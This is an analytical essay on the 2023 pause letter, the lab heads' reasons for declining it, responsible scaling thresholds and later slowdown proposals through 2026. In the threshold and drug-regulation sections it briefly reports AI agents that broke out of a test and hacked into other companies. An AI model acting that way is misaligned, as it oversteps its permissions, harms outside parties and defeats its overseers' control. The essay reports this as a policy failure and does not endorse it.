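The Future of Life Institute compared its proposed pause to one in the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. The biologists relied largely on trust, so the labs might also have managed with less checking. But the biologists were mostly academics who published their work, while the AI labs were competing for customers and had begun to keep their methods secret.

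In late 2026, a check on American labs would be easier to arrange than in 2023. The methods are better understood, and the evaluation group METR has already had access to internal data at Anthropic. Frontier training runs are also much larger than GPT-4's, which makes them harder to hide. But a limit at GPT-4's level would be close to useless, because so many developers can now reach it.

An agreement between the United States and China still can't be verified with much confidence. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). They said these tools were not yet available (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Harack and colleagues estimated that governments could have a reliable system by about 2030 if they began serious work in mid-2025, but the employees were still asking the US government to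 start a year after that date.

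## Whether six months was the wrong term

People who feared AI objected to the six-month term for four reasons. Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite ban, thought it far too short to solve anything. It could also be too long for a lab that paused alone. Altman would rather have stopped training when somebody found a danger than on a set date. He also wondered what the labs would do once the six months were over.

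### Why FLI chose six months

The Future of Life Institute did not explain why it chose six months, either in the letter or in the FAQs it posted on 31 March. Under the question "What do you expect in 6 months?", it wrote that it mainly hoped the competing companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It admitted that the other measures it wanted, such as new regulators and liability rules, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

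Max Tegmark, FLI's president, didn't explain the number that September either. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. If so, the number had to sound reasonable, and it mattered much less whether it was right. Six months probably did sound reasonable, since the labs could hardly have agreed on anything in six weeks and none of them would have considered six years.

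FLI's admission is less damaging than it looks, because FLI had set limited goals for the six months. The labs were to write shared safety protocols during the pause, while governments only had to start on regulation. Work done without a pause gives a rough idea of how long each task takes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the first version of the company's safety policy as taking effect on 19 September 2023, just under six months after the letter. But Anthropic wrote that policy for itself, and FLI wanted rules that all the labs shared and outsiders audited, which would surely have taken longer.

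Six months was about enough for one company to write rules for itself, but governments had not caught up after a year. In *The Pause Letter*, an essay for FLI on the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote that President Biden had signed an executive order, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Aguirre welcomed all this but thought that companies were still creating the most powerful systems "without meaningful oversight".

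People who think the hard part is learning to control AI would consider both periods far too short. Lifland wrote in December 2026 that his group didn't expect researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within "just a year or two". Someone who holds that view could support a six-month pause only as a first step that might make a longer one easier to arrange. FLI made roughly this argument in its FAQs, saying it hoped the pause would "channel the political will" for slower work.

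### Too short for the work and too long for one lab

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said in November 2026 that even six weeks was a "substantial" delay, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, a leading lab that stopped alone for six months could easily lose its lead.

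Six months can therefore be too short for the safety work, yet long enough for a lab that pauses alone to lose its lead. Changing the length wouldn't satisfy both critics, since a longer pause would set a lone lab back further and a shorter one would achieve less. If the work takes longer than the lab's lead, the lab can do it without falling behind only if its rivals stop too, and FLI had asked them all to stop. The complaint that six months was too long repeats the argument about rivals, and it doesn't apply to a pause that every leading lab joined.

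It also assumes that pausing would have cost the lab something, and in spring 2023 it might have cost OpenAI almost nothing.

### Whether the pause would have stopped anyone

Altman responded to the letter on 13 April 2023, complaining that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, and called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect, according to Gizmodo. In June he repeated in India that OpenAI had not started on GPT-5 and had "a lot of work to do" first, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI CEO says GPT-5 training isn’t happening yet* (2023).

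On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" (OpenAI, 2024). It didn't name the model, and it may have trained other large models earlier without saying so. But if this was its first run meant to go well beyond GPT-4, the run began about eight months after a six-month pause would have ended, and OpenAI could have joined the pause without changing its schedule.

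This weakens both the case for the pause and the case against it. If OpenAI wasn't going to train a more powerful model anyway, the pause would have gained very little time, but it could hardly have ruined the company either. Altman used the fact only to make the letter look uninformed. He could also have promised that OpenAI would not train such a model for the next six months. The promise would have been useful because "for some time" only describes a plan, which a company may change when a competitor announces a better model. FLI believed that the labs wanted a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. A promise that didn't require OpenAI to change its plans would have been a fairly easy place to start.

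Any pause with fixed dates may miss a lab altogether, because a large run takes only a few months and the preparation takes much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced its next frontier run 21 months later. Suppose that a lab trains for three months, prepares for 21, and then starts again, and that a six-month pause begins at a random point in this cycle. There is a one-in-eight chance that the pause interrupts a run, which then waits six months. There is a one-in-four chance that a run was due to start during the pause, and it then waits three months on average. The expected delay is:

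(1/8 × 6) + (1/4 × 3) = 1.5 months

In the other five of the eight cases, the pause delays nothing. Real labs don't keep to such a regular schedule, but a six-month pause on large training runs would not delay AI by six months.

Hassabis, whose lab was building Google's Gemini, may have had much more to lose from FLI's six-month pause than Altman did. On 10 May 2023, Google announced that Gemini was still in training. When it released the model that December, it said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. If Google had stopped in April, the pause might well have delayed Gemini by months.

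The words "at least" could also have changed the result for OpenAI. If the labs had waited until they were confident that the risks were manageable, as FLI wanted, and had still lacked that confidence in May 2024, 14 months after the letter, OpenAI could not have gone ahead with the training run it announced that month.

### Hardware overhang

Hassabis's warning that a pause could make things worse depends on hardware overhang, the computing power that builds up while nobody may use it for large training runs. A pause on training doesn't stop anyone from designing better chips or building data centers, so when it ends, the labs can train a far larger model than any before it. Without the pause, they would have reached that size by the same date in several steps, and people would have had time to find out what each intermediate model could do and what was wrong with it.

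The size of the jump depends on how fast computing power grows and how long the pause lasts. If the compute available for the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has grown by:

gᵗ

Frontier training compute has recently grown about four- to fivefold a year. The table shows how much compute would build up during the pause at those rates, or if growth slowed to twofold a year.

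| Length of the pause | Growing 4 times a year | Growing 5 times a year | Slowing to 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 21 months | 11 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Ten years | 1 million | 10 million | 1,000 |

After FLI's six months, the labs could have trained a model with 2 to 2.2 times as much compute as before. That is a small jump, because on the curve OpenAI fitted before training GPT-4, doubling compute brings only about a third of the improvement that a tenfold increase does. Six months of better algorithms, worth about 70 percent more compute, would have raised the total to about 3.5 to 3.9 times. The total might have been a little higher if engineers who couldn't train bigger models had spent the time improving their methods.

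The 21 months in the table run from the end of GPT-4's training to OpenAI's announcement of its next frontier run. In that time, enough computing power could have built up for a jump of 11 to 17 times, even though no pause was in place. OpenAI released better versions of GPT-4 in the meantime, which gave people some of the intermediate steps. But FLI's proposed pause would have allowed those releases too, since it didn't ask labs to stop refining existing models.

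Hassabis asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium, and over that long a period the argument is serious. The table's figures in the millions are an upper limit, because no company could pay for growth like that for a decade. Hassabis's programming prodigy with a data center in the garage would also need better algorithms as well as better chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold in ten years. A training run the size of GPT-4's took about 21,600 A100 chips for 90 days, so a developer would then need the equivalent of about 675, still a lot for a garage data center. If algorithms also kept tripling the value of each operation every year, they would add a gain of almost 60,000-fold over the decade, and with both improvements one home computer could do the job in about a day. A moratorium that left algorithm research alone would therefore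 be much more dangerous than one that also slowed it down.

One reply is that companies buy most of these chips to train bigger models. If they can't train them, they will buy fewer chips, and chip makers will have less money to spend on better designs. As the last column of the table shows, growth of twofold a year instead of fourfold cuts the jump after ten years from about a millionfold to about a thousandfold. Over six months the effect hardly matters, because companies have already placed their orders and can use the chips to serve customers. The reply is therefore most useful in defending a long pause, where the overhang is a real problem, and isn't needed to defend a six-month one.

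A regulator could also raise the limit in steps when the pause ends. If labs can at most double the size of their largest run every few months, they still have to build some of the intermediate models. This would require an authority that the labs obeyed, and FLI's letter provided none for the first six months.

A subtler version of the worry doesn't depend on chips. One commenter on the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* pointed out that progress may partly catch up after a slowdown, so that "powerful AI is delayed but crunch time is shortened". Crunch time means the last stretch before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Suppose it would have run from the 48th month to the 60th, but after an early pause and some catching up, it might run from the 50th to the 61st. Dangerous AI would arrive a month later, but researchers would have 11 months with the most informative models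 instead of 12. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much they can learn from weaker models in the meantime. The effect of a six-month pause is small either way, and this argument supports saving a pause for later more than it supports never having one.

### Pausing when a model proves dangerous

By autumn 2023, people who worried about AI had an alternative to a fixed-term pause. Under a responsible scaling policy, a lab would promise in advance to stop if a model reached a certain level of danger before the safeguards for it were ready. Karnofsky (2023) had spent months helping to get companies to adopt these policies when he explained his views on pausing in *We're Not Ready*. He thought that AI capable of transforming the world could come soon and that the world wasn't ready. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest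 in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's first policy shows how this was supposed to work. The company defined levels of capability and listed the safeguards each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. For example, a lab might decide that a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon needs much better protection against theft. If tests showed that its models were getting close to that ability before its security was good enough, it would have to stop training more powerful models until it had fixed the security.

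This deals with both of Altman's complaints. The lab stops because it has found something dangerous, and it resumes when the safeguards are ready rather than on a fixed date. The lab also gives up nothing while its models are harmless, which makes the promise much easier to sign. But it may be a far bigger promise than FLI's, because the pause has no end if nobody knows how to build the safeguards.

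Under both kinds of pause, a lab whose tests find a serious danger has to stop, but they differ over whether it stops before or after it has built the dangerous model. Aguirre thought that stopping afterward was too late. He wrote that even companies that took safety seriously were experimenting aggressively until their experiments became "manifestly dangerous", and only then considering a pause. He compared this to braking when the front wheels are already over the edge of a cliff.

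Waiting for a test to show danger is risky, because a test can't find a danger that the testers haven't thought of, and someone can steal a finished model before the lab reports the result. A careful policy can reduce the risk by setting the threshold for a pause well below the level of capability that anyone fears. That brings the policy closer to the Future of Life Institute's approach, but the lab will sometimes stop when there is no danger. Few companies will want to do that while their rivals continue.

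### What labs did when they reached a threshold

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, and the company never announced stopping a training run because of it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons. The policy worked as intended, since a lab that has its safeguards ready in time doesn't need to stop, but this left the promise to pause untested.

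On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, a commitment quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version of the commitment allows more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

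The race argument also applies to thresholds. A lab that stops because of its own test still stops alone, and may do so at the worst time for its business, when its models have just become much more capable. The promise to stop was easy to make in 2023 because the thresholds were some way off, but it would have become harder to keep as labs approached them.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the industry to establish a way to slow down or pause together if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Anthropic again warned that slowing down without other developers could backfire.

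Five months later, in a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of its pace, so that one year brings the progress that would otherwise take two. It must also be plausible that AI doing the research, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

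Anthropic did not stop training. Under its policy, it plans at this stage to record the most important AI development work and have AI systems search the records for suspicious behavior by people or other AI systems. It also plans security research, regular tests of whether its models are aligned, and reports that outsiders review. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

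At the end of the month Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run by at least six weeks. ABC News reports that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, which suggests that the threshold did not trigger it. The clearest case of a lab stopping because of something it had found is OpenAI's in July 2026, and OpenAI stopped only after its agents had hacked into other companies. Nobody had set a threshold for that in advance, and the stop looks much like the late braking that Aguirre had described.

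The November threshold also shows how much still depends on judgment when a company puts a number on danger. In August, Anthropic had reported that its leading indicators showed acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner writes that the evaluation group METR, which saw the full version of that report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. A company isn't much safer at 1.97 than at 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

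The measurement may also come too late. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. Letting the company act on what it expects is a sensible response, but outsiders then have to trust its forecasts. Anthropic kept some of those out of METR's public assessment, saying that the material it removed could help other developers go faster. A six-month term may be arbitrary, but it avoids these problems because anyone can tell when it has ended.

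Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop entirely if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gave no test for this, so only Anthropic could say when the condition had been met. In the same essay he proposed that the law should block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a law would be much stronger than a company's own promise if independent testers decided when a model had reached a threshold. It would also stop American competitors that might otherwise pull ahead, though not Chinese ones.

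## Whether they would have backed a pause that everyone kept

Suppose that in April 2023 an authority could have made every developer, in China as well as the United States, stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, and that inspectors could have confirmed that they had stopped. Any objection that would still make sense was about the terms of the pause or pausing itself, rather than whether a pause was feasible.

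Interviewers mostly asked the decliners why they hadn't signed, not whether they would have backed a pause that everyone kept, so their answers give only indirect evidence. The table shows how the test applies to their main objections.

| Objection | Who raised it | What is left if everyone stops and inspectors can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| China or other rivals would carry on | Hinton, Hassabis | Nothing |
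| Nobody could check | Hinton, Hassabis | Nothing |
| AI is too useful to stop | Hinton | Nothing if it was a forecast, all of it if it was a judgment |
| People learn to control AI by building and using it | Hinton, Altman | Most of it for a long pause, little for a short one |
| Six months is too short to help | Hassabis, Yudkowsky | All of it, until somebody proposes a longer term |
| Chips would keep improving during the pause | Hassabis | Most of it for a long pause, little for a short one |
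| Safety standards matter more than a fixed period | Altman | All of it, though different terms could meet it |

If everyone kept the pause, the objections that journalists quoted most often would no longer apply. Neither would Hinton's worry about secret work, which was part of his explanation for not signing. In the longer version of his CNN answer that BigDATAwire (2023) printed, he said right after mentioning China, "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it."

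Both of Hassabis's remaining objections are about the terms of the pause. A longer pause that also limited new data centers would largely meet them, and he told Mallaby that things should go well if people had time to do the work properly. Amodei's 2026 claim that nobody would have known how to use extra time in 2023, by contrast, would count against even a pause that everyone kept. It is the most clearly substantive objection from any of the three lab heads, but he made it only three years after the letter.

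### Whether Hinton meant that AI would be built or that it should be

Hinton kept saying that AI was too useful to stop. He may have meant that people would build it even if asked not to, or that they should build it.

His PBS interview supports the first reading. After listing the benefits, he concluded that these systems "are going to be developed" and that a pause "just wasn't feasible". If he had been thinking mainly of patients who would miss out on better scans, he would presumably have called the request harmful, but he called it unrealistic. At EmTech he allowed that stopping might be rational, as Brown reported. He also told the New York Times that companies shouldn't scale up further until they knew whether they could control the result, which suggests he didn't want larger models without a break.

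But he also said "should" several times that week. He told the BBC that he didn't think people should stop developing AI, and Fortune (2023) presented his tweet that "we should continue to develop it" as a clarification of his position. Deseret News reported that he told the radio program The World that secret research would be almost impossible to rule out, but also that people needed to develop AI to "figure out what the problems are". That second objection applies even to a pause that everyone kept, because such a pause would still delay the discovery of those problems.

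Hinton had backed this view with his own money by investing in Cohere, a company that builds language models. When a reporter asked about the investment in light of his fears, he said he had no plans to pull out because the models still had many helpful uses, according to the Associated Press article *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*.

Most of these remarks concern AI development in general, though, so they don't rule out support for a six-month pause on training bigger models. In the second half of the tweet, Hinton asked for comparable resources for safety. He estimated that safety was getting 1 percent of the money, and he didn't say whether development should go on if the extra funding never came. Even his remark to The World is a weak argument against a short pause, since GPT-4 still had plenty of problems to find.

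Hinton would probably have accepted a six-month pause that everyone kept and opposed a permanent one. His position was less clear by February 2024, when he said that fast or slow was the wrong way to frame the problem, "partly" because nobody could slow things down. "Partly" suggests that he had another reason.

At the same event he called for a ban on open-sourcing big models, meaning publishing them for anyone to download and modify. IT World Canada reports that he compared this practice to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. He supported the ban even though it has the same weakness he saw in the pause, since a company in a country without the ban could publish a model that people everywhere could use. Doubts about foreign cooperation therefore may not fully explain why he rejected the pause.

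### What OpenAI was willing to slow down for

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the February 2023 post that FLI later quoted in its letter, OpenAI wrote of AGI that it was not "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". The company was objecting on grounds of both feasibility and substance, but only to a permanent stop. It also expected that it would probably be important for developers to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". It thought this might be worth doing even if the technical safety problems didn't require it, to give society time to adapt.

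Altman told Senator Hawley that he didn't want a pause of fixed length. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. An international authority would inspect the largest projects. This is fairly close to a pause that everyone kept, though it would slow development rather than stop it.

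Altman seems to have been willing to join a slowdown that everyone kept, but only later. He and his colleagues wrote that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies, and they were planning for AI far beyond GPT-4. They also argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might not work.

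One of Altman's arguments would apply even to a pause that everyone kept. At the Senate hearing, Senator Christopher Coons asked him how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman said that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. He wanted to release models while they were still weak, so that people could find their limits and work out what rules they needed. OpenAI had also written in February that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. If this is right, a long pause would leave researchers and the public with no new models to learn from.

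The argument that people need time with each model before the next one arrives is a poor argument against a six-month pause, and may even favor one. GPT-4 had been public for only 15 days when FLI published its letter, which was hardly enough time for people to understand it, and a pause would have given them more.

### Signers who didn't expect a pause either

The only close study of the signers suggests that they were no more hopeful about a pause than the people who declined. This counts against the idea that people declined because they thought a pause was impossible.

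Struckman and Kupiec did their study for an MIT course in spring 2023. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. About a quarter replied, 21 in interviews and 16 in writing. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

None of the signers interviewed was very confident that a pause was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He signed because its best-known signers gave the letter a chance of public impact.

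Most of the study's conversations took place in late April and early May, when no lab had stopped, so some signers may have remembered being less hopeful in March than they really were. The study also covers only signers. Struckman and Kupiec point out that their sample leaves out people who shared the letter's caution but not its solution, which describes most of the decliners, so it can't show whether doubt was more common among them. But if Hinton and almost all of these signers had the same doubt, it can't be the whole reason he didn't sign.

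People's ideas of what an open letter is for explain more. The signers mostly saw it as a message, some to developers and others to governments. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up".

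Hinton judged the letter as a request, and media attention wasn't reason enough for him to ask for something he thought impossible.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed the extinction statement for its effect on public debate, but the statement required nothing of his company. A professor can sign a letter she half agrees with without changing her work, but if Hassabis had signed the pause letter, reporters would soon have asked when DeepMind was going to stop.

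### Who stood to lose from a pause

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei ran labs that would have had to stop training their next models. Musk and Emad Mostaque, who both signed the letter, had AI companies too. Musk had registered xAI earlier that month, and Mostaque ran Stability AI, a startup best known for its image generator. Neither company had a language model close to GPT-4, so both could have kept training throughout the pause and closed some of the gap.

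All five therefore did what suited their companies. This looks suspicious, but it is weaker evidence of their motives than it seems, because a lab head who sincerely thought the pause was useless would also have declined. Suppose that a purely self-interested lab head would refuse to sign 95 percent of the time, and a sincere one 80 percent of the time. Someone who began with even odds between the two would, after seeing a refusal, put the chance of self-interest at:

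0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent

These figures are invented, but refusing to sign is weak evidence about whether someone would have backed a pause that everyone kept if supporters and opponents of such a pause would both probably have refused. Musk's signature is similarly weak evidence of a commercial motive, because he had been warning about AI for years and would have had reason to sign even without a company of his own.

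People also choose their jobs partly because of what they believe. Someone who thinks that AI is coming anyway, and that careful people should build it first, may well start a lab and later decline to back a pause for the same reason.

People who acted against their employer's interest, or who had no commercial interest to protect, are more informative. Three DeepMind researchers signed although their own lab would have had to stop. Yudkowsky and Singh declined although they had no frontier lab to defend. A commercial stake therefore did not stop everyone who had one from signing, and it was not the only reason people declined.

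Hinton's refusal is more informative than the lab heads' because he left his job soon after the letter came out. He was still working for Google in March. He told PBS that employees who talk to the media tend to consider how their words will affect the company. He thought they should, because it isn't honest to take a company's money and "completely ignore the company's interests". Later, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he recalled becoming acutely aware of the danger in early 2023. Around March, people who shared his fear encouraged him to go public, and he then decided to leave to speak freely. His silence when the letter appeared is therefore very weak evidence of what he thought of it.

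Hinton was free to sign the letter in May but still didn't. When Sreenivasan asked what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really." He kept his stake in Cohere, but Cohere was behind OpenAI, and a pause at GPT-4's level would probably have helped it, so money doesn't explain his refusal well. His decade at Google may still have shaped his view of what companies can be persuaded to do, and that view wouldn't have changed within a week of his leaving.

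### Predicting a refusal while refusing

Hassabis asked who would have stopped. For one of the few labs that mattered, he was among the best people to answer.

When the head of a leading lab says that the labs will never all pause, he is partly predicting his own decision. The other heads conclude that his lab will keep training, which gives them one more reason to do the same. Each can then point to the others as proof that a pause was impossible. Tegmark told The Guardian that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause. If he was right, their public refusals kept them from learning that others wanted one too, and knowing this might have changed their minds.

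This criticism doesn't apply to predictions about China, because neither Hassabis nor Altman could decide what Chinese labs would do. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis says that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, which "seems to be very difficult for the world to do", and compares this to climate change. He had little influence over whether nations agreed. But a six-month pause depended on China much less than a long one would have, so the Western labs' own choices mattered most in 2023. The criticism applies only weakly to Hinton, who had no lab to stop, though calling a pause unrealistic can't have helped to arrange one.

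The lab heads can fairly reply that no single lab could have changed the outcome. If DeepMind had stopped work on Gemini, OpenAI could have carried on with Microsoft's money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced in February that "a race starts today", as Struckman and Kupiec recall. Alphabet, which owned DeepMind, could also have overruled Hassabis. A lab that expects its rivals to train does better by training too, even if it would much prefer that everyone paused.

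Hinton applied this reasoning to his own career, though he called it an excuse. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself for his life's work with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). He was probably right that somebody else would have done the research.

The reply is more convincing for one lab than for several together. Suppose that each of the four labs in Zvi's count had a one-in-ten chance of joining a pause, whatever the others did. A lab that decided to join would raise the chance of a complete pause from zero to one in a thousand, which is hardly worth falling behind for. But Hassabis, Altman and Amodei ran three of the likely four. Each of them could truthfully say that his own decision made almost no difference, but if all three had joined, the chance would have been one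 in ten.

The reply also answers only the charge that they should have stopped alone. They could instead have said publicly that they would stop if the other leading labs did and outsiders could confirm it. A lab that makes this promise gives up very little if the others refuse. OpenAI came closest in May 2023, when it wrote that developers "could collectively agree" on a speed limit, but it didn't say it would accept one. Anthropic made such an offer in June 2026. A month later Hassabis proposed that labs coordinate a slowdown if testing uncovered major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

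Three such promises in April 2023 would have at least partly answered Hassabis's question about who would have stopped. They might still not have produced a pause, because the labs would also have had to agree on an inspector, a compute limit and what to do about China, and the talks could have failed over any of these.

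## What they did when other slowdowns were proposed

After 2023, people proposed several other slowdowns with different terms. A researcher who had objected only to the timing or terms of FLI's pause would likely have supported a later proposal that fixed those problems, while one who opposed holding AI back at all would likely have rejected the later proposals too.

The test is imperfect because AI changed a lot in those three years, and someone who backs a slowdown in 2026 may have opposed every slowdown in 2023. The table includes Musk, who signed the pause letter, for comparison.

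| Person | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Slowing down without stopping, 2026 | A pause that everyone joined, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Didn't sign | Signed | Called Amodei's proposal sensible | No direct answer known |
| Demis Hassabis | Didn't sign | Didn't sign | Proposed it, if tests found major risks | Would probably support it |
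| Sam Altman | Didn't sign | Didn't sign | Endorsed Amodei's essay | No direct answer known |
| Dario Amodei | Didn't sign | Didn't sign | Proposed it | Would support it, if verified and if China joined |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Didn't sign | Endorsed Amodei's essay | No direct answer known |

### A ban with conditions instead of a date

On 22 October 2025, FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

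FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence dealt with several complaints about the pause letter. It had no fixed length, so nobody could call it too short. It also didn't cover the tools that Hinton kept praising, such as AI that reads medical scans. But FLI again didn't say who would carry out inspections or how to get China to join. It also didn't explain how a lab could know before training a model whether the result would be superintelligent, or who would decide whether scientists agreed.

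Hinton signed this time, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons he gave in 2023. A ban that may last for decades is much harder to arrange than a six-month pause, because China would have far more time to catch up and inspectors would have to monitor far more computers. If he had declined in 2023 only because he doubted that a pause was feasible, he should have declined again.

Hinton most likely signed FLI's later call for a ban on superintelligence because it asked for something different from the pause letter. In 2023 he had talked about the letter as if it asked people to stop working on AI, and he thought AI was too useful for that. He could support a ban on superintelligence without giving up any of the uses he had listed. He may also have become more willing to sign a call for something he didn't expect to happen, as most of the 2023 signers had done.

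Hassabis, Altman and Amodei did not sign. For Hassabis, this is consistent with what he told Mallaby, because the statement gave no assurance that the whole world would stop. Altman's absence is a little harder to explain, because he had told the Senate that he didn't want a "calendar-clock pause", and this proposal set no dates. But he had wanted safety standards that a model could pass, and "strong public buy-in" is not that kind of standard, since a company could satisfy every scientist and still have to wait for the public. He was also running a company that openly planned to build superintelligence, so he would have been calling for a ban on his own project.

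### Hinton on superintelligence and on AI in general

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that the warning was sensible. He said nobody knew whether people could keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build them until somebody had solved that problem (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

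Three weeks later Hinton sounded much as he had in 2023. In an interview on 6 October, he said that AI would not really stop and that the risks were no reason to refuse to use it, according to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He thought it was already too valuable in science, medicine and education, and had too much money behind it.

The two remarks are consistent if Hinton wants to hold back superintelligence and let other AI development continue. He did not make that distinction clearly in 2023, but his signature in 2025 suggests that he makes it now.

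In October he also proposed enforcing it by requiring companies to prove that an AI product is safe before they release it, as drug makers must do for the US Food and Drug Administration. He had just attended a closed briefing for senators where this idea came up. The briefing made him slightly more optimistic about politicians, though he pointed out that the senators who attended were the ones already worried about AI. He thought governments might have only a year or two to prepare.

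How much this would slow AI down depends on which part of drug regulation lawmakers copy. The FDA approves a drug for sale only after years of development. A similar rule for AI would let a lab train any model it liked, as long as it kept the model to itself. But the agents that attacked other companies in July 2026 broke out of a test, so approval before sale would have come too late. Drug companies also need the FDA's permission before they first test a new drug on people. A similar rule for AI would require permission to train a very capable model or to let it act on its own inside the company, and that could stop a training run.

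Hinton's forecasts have also changed. In November he told PBS he used to think superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away, but that people inside the big technology companies now feared it could arrive within a few years. The interview is translated into Chinese in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He also said people would be unable to control AI much smarter than themselves, so they had to build AI that cares about them as a mother cares about her baby. He thought this was possible, but said hardly anybody was working on it.

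If he is right about that, a slowdown is worth more than he allowed in February 2024, when he said slowing down wouldn't solve the problem. Researchers who have barely started on a problem need time more than anything else. He has apparently not said in 2026 whether he would back a pause on all frontier training if every country joined. But his objection was clearly not substantive when it came to superintelligence. He rejected stopping AI altogether in 2023, and he still does.

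### Hassabis on a pause that everyone joined

Hassabis has answered the question more directly than Hinton. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He said, "I think so."

This is what one would expect from someone who objected on grounds of feasibility. He had declined in 2023 because nobody could say who would stop or who would check, and Chang's question removed both problems, but not his worry that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium. She didn't specify a length, and he may have had in mind a fairly short pause, or one that covered new data centers.

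Hassabis risked nothing by giving this answer, since he could be confident that no such pause was coming. His proposal in July, that the labs coordinate a slowdown if testing uncovered major risks, is better evidence because the labs could have adopted it. It would have let them carry on as usual until a test revealed a major risk. The record supports the view that he objected to the pause's design, and he may also have thought in 2023 that no design would work yet.

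### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 people who worked at the leading labs signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of AI development as it becomes automated, according to a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to headlines collected in The AI Daily Brief.

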